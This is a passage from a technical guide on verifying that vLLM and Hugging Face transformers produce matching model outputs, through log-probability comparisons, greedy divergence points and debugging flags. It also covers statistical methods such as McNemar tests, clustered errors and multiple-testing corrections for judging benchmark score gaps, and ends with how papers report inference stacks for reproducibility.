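The token IDs have to match exactly for every prompt. Building a prompt involves no rounding, so even one mismatch is a fault to fix before going on.

The evaluator can check the settings by comparing vLLM's request log with `model.generation_config` and the arguments of the `generate` call in transformers. The comparison should cover the temperature, the filters, the repetition penalty, the length limit, the stop tokens and the number format.

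Printing the values in use is more reliable than reading the script. The script in the forum post *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results* set vLLM's temperature to 0.00000001, which vLLM raises to 0.01, so that run was probably sampling, despite the `temperature=0` in the post's title.

### Scoring one fixed text

When each engine generates its own answer, one different token changes the context for every token after it. Scoring a fixed text avoids this because both engines calculate probabilities for the same tokens in the same context. A suitable text is the prompt followed by the first 128 tokens of the greedy answer from transformers, saved as token IDs.

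In vLLM, the `prompt_logprobs` setting returns the log-probabilities of the tokens in a prompt. In transformers, one forward pass gives the logits at every position.

```python
import torch
from vllm import SamplingParams

# llm and model are set beforehand; ids holds the prompt and the
# fixed continuation, and n is the number of prompt tokens

# vLLM
params = SamplingParams(temperature=0, max_tokens=1, prompt_logprobs=0)
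out = llm.generate({"prompt_token_ids": ids}, params)[0]
vllm_lp = [out.prompt_logprobs[t][ids[t]].logprob
           for t in range(n, len(ids))]

# transformers
x = torch.tensor([ids], device=model.device)
with torch.inference_mode():
    logits = model(x).logits[0].float()
logp = torch.log_softmax(logits, dim=-1)
hf_lp = [logp[t - 1, ids[t]].item() for t in range(n, len(ids))]

gaps = [a - b for a, b in zip(vllm_lp, hf_lp)]
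rmse = (sum(g * g for g in gaps) / len(gaps)) ** 0.5
```

The transformers part uses `t - 1` because the logits at one position predict the next token. If the two models don't fit on the GPU together, the evaluator can save vLLM's values and load the transformers model afterwards.

The last line calculates the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For T tokens, with log-probabilities a_t in vLLM and b_t in transformers,

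RMSE = √( (1/T) Σ_t (a_t − b_t)² ).

The values below are the first five from the forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, where a user scored two sentences in FP16 with the very small model OPT-125M.

| Token | vLLM | transformers | Gap | Squared gap, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.9705 | −13.9688 | 0.0017 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −10.7908 | −10.7891 | 0.0017 | 3.1 |
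| 3 | −0.4783 | −0.4761 | 0.0023 | 5.2 |
| 4 | −7.7201 | −7.7188 | 0.0013 | 1.7 |
| 5 | −4.5974 | −4.5938 | 0.0036 | 13.3 |

The squared gaps add up to 26.2 millionths. Dividing by five gives 5.2 millionths, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is 0.0023. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the fifth token contributes half of the sum. Over all 28 tokens in the thread, the average gap was 0.0015, the largest was 0.0065 and the RMSE was again 0.0023.

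The `.float()` in the code converts the logits to FP32 before the log-softmax. The user's script left it out, so its transformers values are rounded to FP16. FP16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart, and this rounding alone could explain the gaps on the first two tokens.

The same omission can cause larger errors in BF16. In the thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, vLLM gave one token a log-probability of −0.668 and transformers gave it −0.602. The user then applied the formula from the transformers half of the script to vLLM's own logits and also got −0.602. The user suspected vLLM's log-softmax, but it is more likely that the script caused the gap by dividing BF16 logits by the temperature of 0.7 and rounding the results to BF16 again. This rounding can shift each result between 16 and 32 by up to 0.06, which is about the size of the gap.

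The thread also reports relative errors in the log-probabilities, which averaged 5% and reached 38%. Absolute gaps are a better measure, because a relative error can be large when the probability barely changes. For example, if a token's log-probability changes from −0.0010 to −0.0014, the relative error is 40%, but its probability falls by only 0.04 percentage points. The average change in probability in the thread was 0.56 percentage points.

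### How large a gap is normal

The normal size depends mainly on the number format. The table gives reference values for engines compared with transformers.

| Comparison | Format | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M in vLLM, two sentences | FP16 | 0.002 |
| Five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, most engines | FP16 | Below 0.01 |
| Three Qwen-family models in vLLM | BF16 | About 0.03 to 0.04 |

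The second row comes from Pape and colleagues, who measured the error on the most likely token. They found consistently larger errors for reasoning models than for standard ones.

The third row is an estimate based on Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), *Where Rounding Happens Matters*. They generated text in vLLM, recalculated the log-probabilities in transformers and averaged the signed gaps. This average, which was between 0.0004 and 0.0007 per token, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For small gaps, the divergence is about half the mean squared gap, which gives an RMSE of 0.03 to 0.04. The larger value is plausible because BF16 steps are eight times as wide as FP16 steps, and because sampled text contains more unlikely tokens, whose log-probabilities are less stable.

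It is therefore reasonable to investigate an RMSE above about 0.02 in FP16 or 0.05 in BF16. An error of 0.1 changes a token's probability by about 10%, and in an ordinary model rounding is unlikely to explain an error that large.

Mixture-of-experts models are an exception. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with vLLM on three models. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest differences were about as large as those caused by storing the KV cache in FP8. The researchers treated these differences as too large to be harmless noise and left transformers out of their main baseline for that model.

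Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that evaluators can set their own limit by making a small, known change to a trusted set-up and measuring its effect. An evaluator could score the fixed text in vLLM with a normal KV cache and again with `--kv-cache-dtype fp8`. If transformers differs from normal vLLM by more than the FP8 run does, the gap needs an explanation.

The pattern of the gaps in token probability also helps identify their cause. Large gaps from the first token suggest that the prompts differ. If one engine gives likely tokens higher probabilities and unlikely tokens lower ones than the other engine does, it may be applying a temperature below 1. Gaps that grow along the text could come from a fault in how an engine numbers positions or limits attention to nearby tokens.

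The evaluator should look at the largest gap as well as the RMSE, because a few tokens with large gaps hardly affect an average over thousands. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared inference engines with training software. The average difference in a token's probability was small, but the largest could reach 1.0, meaning that a token was almost certain in one program and almost impossible in the other.

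### Where the greedy answers split

Scoring a fixed text doesn't test the code that picks the next token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The greedy comparison tests part of this code, and reading a few sampled answers tests more of it.

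For each prompt, the evaluator records the divergence index k, the position of the first token that differs between the two set-ups. This index is more useful for finding faults than Pape and colleagues' normalized score, which depends on the answer's length. If the outputs first differ at token 65, the normalized score is 0.65 for a 100-token answer and 0.0065 for a 10,000-token answer, although the cause may be the same.

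Some differences between the two set-ups' outputs are normal, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Yuan and colleagues tested twelve vLLM set-ups, whose outputs first differed at about token 65 in BF16 and token 395 in FP16. Two set-ups would usually agree for longer than all twelve did.

Early splits can also be harmless. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched between correct set-ups that used the same random seed. If each token has a 2% chance of differing, about ten of 100 answers will split within the first five tokens. If most of the 100 split that early, the prompts or settings probably differ.

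To judge a single split, the evaluator can compare the log-probabilities of the two competing tokens in one engine. The difference between these log-probabilities equals the difference between the tokens' logits. BF16 represents values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so for logits in that range, a difference of one or two steps is an ordinary near-tie. A difference of 1 means that one token was about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and rounding should rarely reverse their order.

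Once the two answers diverge, the text after that point provides no further evidence about the arithmetic. To get more evidence from the same answers, the evaluator can run each complete vLLM answer through transformers in one forward pass and count how often vLLM's token was also the most likely one in transformers. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this check for greedy answers.

The match rate alone can miss a fault, because more than 95% of tokens often still matched when the configuration had small errors. The size of the logit gaps at the mismatches therefore matters too. Using those gaps, Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, while detecting an FP8 cache typically required 1,000 to 5,000. Comparing 100 continuations of 128 tokens each gives 12,800 tokens, which should be enough to detect either.

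### Lengths, endings and final answers

Average length can hide large differences between individual answers. If half the answers are 200 tokens longer in vLLM and the other half are 200 tokens shorter, the average lengths are equal. Pape and colleagues therefore calculate both the signed difference, which shows whether one engine writes more, and the absolute difference, which shows how much individual answers change. They treat an absolute difference of up to 25 tokens (one or two sentences) as normal.

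The evaluator should then count, for each set-up, how many responses ended normally, reached the length limit or ended in a tool call, and how many contained no answer the harness could extract. The counts should be close between the two set-ups. Some final answers will differ even when both set-ups are correct, and 100 prompts are too few to judge a small difference in score.

### Finding the cause

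If the test fails, the evaluator can simplify vLLM one feature at a time, keeping each change and repeating the scoring and greedy steps after it. The last change before the problem disappears points to the cause.

- **Model code.** `--model-impl transformers` makes vLLM use the transformers code for the architecture, but vLLM keeps its own attention and KV cache. If the problem disappears, vLLM's code for that architecture is the likely cause. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be in the serving code or the settings.
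- **Prefix caching.** `--no-enable-prefix-caching` turns it off. Requests for prompt log-probabilities don't read this cache by default, so a caching fault may affect generated answers while the fixed-text scores look normal.
- **CUDA graphs.** `--enforce-eager` turns them off, along with compilation, which changes how vLLM rounds.
- **Batching.** `--max-num-seqs 1` limits vLLM to one request at a time. This matters for a fault that appears only when the evaluator moves on to normal load.
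- **Precision.** Running both engines in FP32 removes most rounding differences. The user who had seen an average relative error of 5% in BF16 found errors below 1% in FP32.

Ke and colleagues explain that compilation affects rounding because compiled code can combine several operations in one kernel and keep the intermediate results in FP32, while separate kernels round them to BF16 after each operation. When the researchers changed transformers to keep FP32 results in three such places, the estimated divergence from vLLM fell by 9.1% to 25.5%, so most of it had other causes.

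Changing only the SwiGLU operation, one of the three places, increased the divergence for two of the three models. Higher precision in one engine can therefore worsen agreement, so the evaluator should raise it in both.

Another test checks prefill and decode separately. The `prompt_logprobs` call scores the whole text in prefill. According to vLLM, the debugging setting `trace_decode_token_ids` forces the engine to produce a given sequence during decode while still calculating the real log-probabilities. If the prefill values agree with transformers but the decode values don't, the fault is probably in the KV cache or the decode kernels.

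A changed answer doesn't prove the evaluator has found the cause, because each of these options also changes the rounding and can reverse a near-tie by chance. The RMSE and the token match rate over all 100 prompts are better evidence.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Most greedy answers split within five tokens | Different prompts or settings | Token IDs, then the repetition penalty |
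| Answers are much shorter in one engine | Length limit or stop string | Finish reasons; vLLM's `max_tokens` defaults to 16 |
| Empty answers | Reasoning parser or refused requests | Complete output and server errors |
| Endless repetition | Missing stop token, or a greedy loop | Stop-token list, then a sampled run |
| Small log-probability gaps throughout | Rounding | FP32 in both engines |
| Large log-probability gaps throughout | Quantized weights or cache, or processed log-probabilities | Formats in the start-up log, then `--logprobs-mode` |
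| Only one model family disagrees | vLLM's code for that architecture | `--model-impl transformers`, then another vLLM version |
| Agreement one at a time but not under load | Batching or prefix caching | `--max-num-seqs 1`, then no prefix caching |

### How model makers test other companies' servers

Several developers of open-weight models publish tests for companies that run these models for customers. The tests have exposed serious faults, including some in vLLM.

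Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, released a test of 4,000 requests that may need tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running it on Kimi K2 in vLLM 0.11.0. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls, and vLLM made 218. The problem was also visible in the finish reasons, since 3,705 of vLLM's responses ended as ordinary text, compared with 2,679 of Moonshot's.

To find the cause, the post's author applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished text to the completions endpoint. Most of the failures disappeared, so the model code couldn't be the main problem. vLLM had dropped the argument that adds the generation prompt, because Kimi's tokenizer accepted it without listing it as a named parameter. The author also found two smaller faults. An empty message reached the template in a form it couldn't handle, and vLLM's parser rejected tool calls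 with slightly irregular IDs.

After the fixes, the model made about 1,000 valid tool calls on vLLM. Part of the remaining gap arose because the model sometimes called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting the tokens the model can choose. Results from a developer's own service therefore don't always reflect the weights alone.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures separately whether a host calls tools at the right times and whether the calls are valid. For the timing it uses an F1 score,

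F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the host's tool-calling responses for which Moonshot's service also called a tool, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool-calling responses that the host matched. For the repaired vLLM set-up, P was 82.0% and R was 85.2%, so F1 was 83.6%.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how closely repeated runs of Moonshot's own service agree. In those runs, the service's F1 averaged 84% and was never below 82.71%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. By this measure, vLLM agreed with the official service about as closely as the service's own runs agreed with each other, although only 76% of vLLM's calls were valid. In the November 2025 results, all the calls from Groq, another host, were valid, but its F1 was only 69.5%. Evaluators can set their own limits in the same way, by first running the reference set-up more than once and comparing the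 results.

OpenAI's test for gpt-oss is simpler. In *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, Kundel (2025) says a host should have no invalid requests and score above 90% on both pass@k (the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the share on which all k succeed). Kundel calls this a smoke test and recommends following it with AIME, at 16 attempts per problem, and GPQA, at eight.

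Such benchmark runs can reveal faults that a tool test misses. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME 32 times at each host. The median score was 93.3% at most hosts but 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used "medium" instead of "high". After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3%.

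MiniMax publishes a similar test for its M2 model, and Moonshot has since expanded its own. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the expanded test, which first checks that the host enforces the right decoding settings. Hosts must pass this check before any benchmark. Kimi's developers had found that wrong decoding settings caused a significant share of the odd scores users reported.

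The newer test also includes AIME problems with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, because KV cache bugs and damage from quantization may not show up in short answers. The whole test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. An evaluator with a 100-prompt test can catch some of the same problems by letting a few answers run as long as the real benchmark allows.

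## Deciding whether a score gap means anything

In Pape and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 30B got 90 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right in transformers and about 80 in vLLM. To judge whether that gap of five percentage points would appear again on other questions, the evaluator also needs to know what else could have produced it and how many individual answers changed.

### Four sources of variation

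| Source of variation | Example | Do more runs reduce it? | Do more questions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Another 198 questions might suit the model better | No | Yes |
| Sampling | Different random draws at temperature 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Run-to-run noise within one engine | Different batches on a busy server | Yes | Yes |
| Systematic difference between engines | A doubled BOS token | No | No |

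Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. The score is then an estimate of the model's average over that larger set, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of the estimate's error. With n questions and K answers to each,

SE = √( (V_q + V_s / K) / n ).

V_q measures how much the model's expected score varies from question to question, and V_s measures how much its repeated answers to one question vary. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, so V_q is 1/12 and V_s is 1/6. On 198 questions, that gives a standard error of 3.6 points with one answer per question, 2.5 with four and 2.2 with 16. Sampling more answers per question cannot reduce the standard error below 2.1 points.

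Run-to-run noise averages out in the same way if the runs vary independently. Qwen3 30B's GPQA score in vLLM had a standard deviation of 1.44 points across runs, so this noise gives the average of twelve runs a standard error of only about 0.4 points. It therefore can't explain a gap of five points.

The formula doesn't account for systematic differences between engines. If a doubled BOS token lowers the score in every run, adding runs makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the error. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the variation within an engine separately from the differences between engines.

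Greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem. In another of Miller's examples, a true/false test, setting the temperature to 0 turns every expected score into 0 or 1. V_s disappears, but V_q triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error on 198 questions is again 3.6 points, and rerunning can no longer reduce it.

The choice of questions matters only if the claim is about more than the benchmark's own questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where people care only about those questions. Most benchmark scores, though, are meant to measure a wider ability.

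### Counting the answers that changed

For a test of n questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p from one run is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 198 questions, that is about 3.5 points for either 90 or 80 right answers. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, so the five-point gap between them would look like ordinary noise.

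But the scores aren't independent, because both engines answered the same questions. A hard question is hard for both, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Only questions that one engine got right and the other got wrong contribute to the gap.

McNemar's test uses just those questions. Let b be the number that only the first engine got right and c the number that only the second got right. If neither engine scores higher on average, each changed question is like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. When b is larger than c,

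p = 2 × Σ_{k=b}^{b+c} C(b + c, k) / 2^(b+c),

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of b + c.

A net loss of ten questions can arise in many ways. Here are two.

| | 16 changed answers | 40 changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right only in transformers (b) | 13 | 25 |
| Right only in vLLM (c) | 3 | 15 |
| Gap | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.02 | 0.15 |
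| Paired standard error | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Approximate 95% interval for the gap | 1.2 to 8.9 | −1.2 to 11.3 |

Sixteen coins can land in 65,536 equally likely ways. Of these, 560 have 13 heads, 120 have 14, 16 have 15 and one has 16, a total of 697, or 1.06%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 2.1%. With 40 changed answers, a split of 25 to 15 or more uneven happens by chance about 15% of the time.

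The first case is fairly good evidence that this vLLM set-up scores lower on questions of this kind. The second is weak evidence, although the scores are identical. The paired standard errors come from

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

The calculation takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

# a and b hold True or False for the same questions, in the same order
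only_a = sum(x and not y for x, y in zip(a, b))
only_b = sum(y and not x for x, y in zip(a, b))
changed = only_a + only_b
p = binomtest(only_a, changed, 0.5).pvalue if changed else 1.0
```

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version that tests only for losses, which halves the p-value when there is a loss. That suits quantized weights, where the worry is that the model got worse. Either of two engines could score higher, so the two-sided version is appropriate for comparing them unless the evaluator chose a direction before seeing the results.

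If each question has several sampled answers, the evaluator should average their scores within each engine, then take the difference between the engines for each question. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. Treating ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 independent observations makes the error bars too narrow, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

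Single scores on very small benchmarks need a different interval from the usual 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves all 30 AIME problems, that interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is included in the Python library SciPy.

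### How small a gap a benchmark can detect

Miller and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, both give sample-size formulas for paired tests. For right-or-wrong scores and small gaps, the number of questions needed is about

n = 7.85 × f / δ²,

where f is the share of questions on which exactly one set-up is right and δ is the true gap. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

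| Share of questions that change (f) | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,924 | 981 | 436 |
| 10% | 7,849 | 1,962 | 872 |
| 20% | 15,698 | 3,924 | 1,744 |

On GPQA Diamond, a single pair of runs can reliably detect a gap of about six points or more if 10% of the questions switch between right and wrong, and about nine or more if 20% do.

Kübler and colleagues tested the method on a much larger scale. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, with vLLM in BF16 as the baseline. Switching to transformers changed whether the answer was marked correct on 2.76% of the questions, but the overall score changed by only 0.08 points, which wasn't significant. Using an FP8 cache in vLLM lowered the score by 0.79 points, as 1,241 answers went from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. A drop this large would be very unlikely by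 chance alone (one-sided p = 0.00002).

The abstract's claim that the tests can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3% to real degradation is stronger than the evidence for it. The figure comes from Llama 3.3 70B with an FP8 cache, where the score dropped by 0.29 points and the one-sided p-value from all the questions together was 0.025. The study tested 17 variants, and this result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for that many tests. An 8-bit version of the same model dropped by 0.61 points with a p-value of 0.00001, which would still be significant after the correction.

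Sampling more answers per question can make smaller score gaps detectable on a small benchmark. Miller calculates that going from one to ten answers per question reduces the smallest detectable gap between two models on 198 questions from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8, because the calculation uses 1/9 for a variance that should be 1/12 under Miller's own assumptions. Wang's estimates from real models are more encouraging. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, a gap between typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and eight in a paired one. With paired tests and averaging over many answers per question, two to four points were enough.

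### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text, or the same question in several languages. If the model misunderstands a text, it may get every question about it wrong.

Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

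Here s_ic is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. The same formula works for comparing two engines when applied to the differences between their scores on each question. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one.

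Including several variants of one question can increase the uncertainty in a score even more. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a GSM8K-style problem from one template by changing details. When every problem came from a different template, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points. With ten versions from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

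Not every grouping needs this correction. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Four were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, rising to six when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters. But a new version of MMLU-Pro would presumably cover the same subjects, so they aren't a random sample in the way that reading passages are. Qiu shows on MATH500 that groups of this sort can look like clusters, and that the problem disappears when every test has the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. The count of six is therefore probably too high.

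### A ranking that reversed

The models changed order only once in Pape and colleagues' study, when R1 Distill beat Qwen3 4B by one question on GPQA in LMDeploy. This shows that a close ranking can mean little. The table gives the number of questions each model got right in each of the six engines.

| Engine | Qwen3 4B | R1 Distill | Qwen3 4B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy | 70 | 71 | −1 |
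| vLLM (average) | 69 | 67 | 2 |
| transformers | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| SGLang | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| llama.cpp | 77 | 63 | 14 |
| Ollama | 75 | 54 | 21 |

A one-question lead is never significant, because its exact p-value is always 1. Qwen3's five-question lead in transformers can't reach the 5% level either. In the best case, the models would differ on only five questions and Qwen3 would get all five right, which gives a p-value of 0.06. Two different models normally disagree on far more questions than that, which makes the p-value higher.

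The reversal suggests that GPQA Diamond is too small to separate these models reliably, and that the choice of engine can decide which of two such close models scores higher. It doesn't show that LMDeploy favours R1 Distill, because when the researchers changed how LMDeploy breaks ties between equal logits, R1 Distill answered seven fewer questions correctly, enough to put it behind Qwen3's existing LMDeploy score.

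The other 19 rankings kept the same order as in transformers. Each of the 20 rankings contains ten pairs of models, so only one of the 200 pairs changed places. This is good evidence that large leads hold when the engine changes.

### Equal scores, different answers

In Kübler and colleagues' comparison of transformers with vLLM, 2.76% of 25,282 questions is about 700 changed verdicts. The score hardly moved because transformers gained about 360 questions and lost about 340. For a comparison of average scores, this is harmless. It matters when somebody uses the individual answers:

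- **Error analysis.** A list of the questions a model fails, or a claim that it fails a particular kind, may partly describe the engine.
- **Safety tests.** A single harmful answer can matter whatever the average is, and a prompt that fails to break the model in one engine may succeed in another. Sampling several answers per prompt makes such cases easier to find.
- **Filtering training data.** A team that keeps only the problems a model can solve would keep almost the same number with either engine here, but about 3% of the problems would be different ones.

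A disagreement rate also needs a baseline, which is the rate between repeated runs of the same set-up. When Kübler and colleagues repeated their vLLM run with the same command, 6.6% of the verdicts on the MATH benchmark changed, with 162 going from correct to incorrect and 166 from incorrect to correct. Moving from eight H100 GPUs to one changed 6.8%, and moving to A100s changed 7.4%. Someone who saw only the 7.4% might attribute it to the GPU, although repeating the same run changed nearly as many verdicts.

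### Testing many gaps at once

When there are no real differences, a 5% significance level gives an average of one false alarm in 20 tests. An evaluator who runs 20 independent tests then has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Three common corrections reduce this risk.

Bonferroni's correction divides 5% by the number of tests, m, and applies that limit to every p-value. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Both keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. According to *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Holm's procedure does this even when the tests depend on each other, whatever the form of dependence, which is useful when they share a model. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values in the same way, finds the largest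 k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 5%/m, and counts the first k results as significant. It controls the expected share of false alarms among those results, so it finds more results significant.

Suppose an evaluator compares vLLM with transformers on five benchmarks, and the p-value of 0.021 is the GPQA result from above.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
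|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One result is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is the better choice for a published claim about a particular benchmark. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for problems, where a false alarm only means checking a result again. The correction must count every comparison the evaluator made, not just those in the final report.

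One test can replace many if the only question is whether a set-up is worse overall. Kübler and colleagues add up the lost and gained questions from all the benchmarks and run a single McNemar test. This works well when a fault slightly affects every benchmark, but it can miss a fault in one small benchmark when the others contribute thousands of unaffected questions.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that reads per-question results from EleutherAI's harness and runs paired tests with the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In a published MMLU table of nine models, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking weren't significant after correction for all 36 pairs. The test had to be unpaired because the individual answers weren't public. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

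With enough questions, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Masoudian and colleagues found that running Gemma 3 1B through LangChain moved its greedy scores by an average of only 0.2 points, yet two of 11 metrics differed significantly after correction. Reports should therefore give the size of the gap and its confidence interval alongside the p-value.

### A decision guide

1. **Run both models on one inference stack.** If a rival's stack is unknown, rerun the rival instead of using its published score. If that is impossible, say that the gap includes an unknown engine effect.
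2. **Compare the models question by question.** Report the gap, its 95% interval and the number of questions each model alone got right, and correct for the number of comparisons.
3. **Run both models on a second engine and report both gaps.** The important figure is the change in the gap between the models. An engine that lowers both scores by two points leaves it alone.
4. **Use the table to decide.**

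| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The same model leads in both engines, and its lead is significant and larger than the change in the gap | The lead is credible for this kind of question |
| The same model leads in both, but significantly in only one | The lead is tentative; add questions or sampled answers |
| The gap is smaller than its change between engines, or the order reverses | Unresolved |
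| One model's score changes much more than the other's | Look for a fault before comparing the models |

Checking a score in a second engine can reveal errors that no significance test would. In Kübler and colleagues' study, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, against 57.2% for the original. The loss was highly statistically significant and looked like damage from quantization. But a spot check in transformers showed a much smaller loss, which pointed to a bug in vLLM.

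If a gap is "unresolved", one model may still be better than the other. A larger benchmark may separate them, but more runs on the same engine can't remove that engine's effect on the gap.

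## Recording the run so that others can repeat it

Fewer than half of recent papers that use open-weight models link to a repository with a file listing the required software. Without such a file, a reader who wants to repeat the work has to guess most of the inference stack.

### What papers report now

Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers accepted between 2023 and 2025 at five major conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a language model to pick out the 9,018 papers in which researchers ran open-weight text models, and to search those papers for the engine's name and links to code. They also checked the linked GitHub repositories for files that list dependencies or define a whole environment, such as `requirements.txt` or a Dockerfile.

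| What the survey found | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code or a project page | 6,761 of 9,018 | 75% |
| Dependency or environment file, among papers with a GitHub link | 3,860 of 6,098 | 63% |
| Name of the engine, among papers without a link | 820 of 2,257 | 36% |
| Name of the engine, among papers whose repository had no code | 180 of 460 | 39% |

The 63% is a share of all the repositories, including the 460 without code. Among the other 5,638, the share is 68%. About 1,700 papers, or 19% of all 9,018, had neither usable code nor the name of the engine.

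Even a dependency file may not identify the engine's version. If it lists `vllm` without a version number, the installer picks a version that is recent at the time. The survey also counted files such as a Makefile, which may not mention the engine at all. Readers could therefore probably recover the engine's version from a smaller share of papers than these figures suggest.

The sorting was fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 papers by hand at each stage and agreed with the language model on 88% of them for relevance, 96% for code links and 94% for engines. But the filter admitted papers that used open-weight models through a hosted service, so the 9,018 include some whose authors didn't run the models on their own machines.

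*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 benchmark results in one database and found that 98% of the rows didn't identify the platform that ran the model. That figure exaggerates the problem because the platform field is meant for hosted services, local engines have their own field, and a single source supplied 71% of the results. When the 31 source formats had equal weight, 27% of rows named the platform. Only 23% gave the temperature, which every run has.

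### Why the version is part of the result

According to vLLM, even its repeatable modes give the same results only on the same version and hardware. The September 2026 release notes for one upgrade, *v0.29.0*, cover 594 commits (individual changes to the code). At least six of these could affect a score even if the evaluator runs the same command.

| Change in vLLM 0.29.0 | Runs it affects |
|---|---|
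| Model Runner V2, the code that prepares batches and runs the model, becomes the default | Nearly all |
| A different all-reduce becomes the default | Models split across several NVIDIA GPUs |
| Olmo 3 moves to the model code from transformers | Olmo 3 |
| Corrected merging of cached and new attention results | Prompts partly in the prefix cache, with FlashInfer kernels |
| Seeds survive in batches that mix seeded and unseeded requests | Sampled runs with seeds on only some requests |
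| vLLM checks the weight files for a separate output layer | Models whose configuration wrongly says they have none |

The caching fix corrects more than ordinary rounding. When an engine calculates attention separately for cached and new tokens, each part gives an output, o, and the logarithm of its total attention weight, L. The engine then merges them:

o = (e^L₁ o₁ + e^L₂ o₂) / (e^L₁ + e^L₂).

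Suppose L should be 2 for both parts, so each contributes half of the result. If L for the first part comes out as 2.9 because it is on a different scale, that part contributes 71%. According to the notes, the fix normalizes L before merging, because the logits had diverged when the prefix cache was in use.

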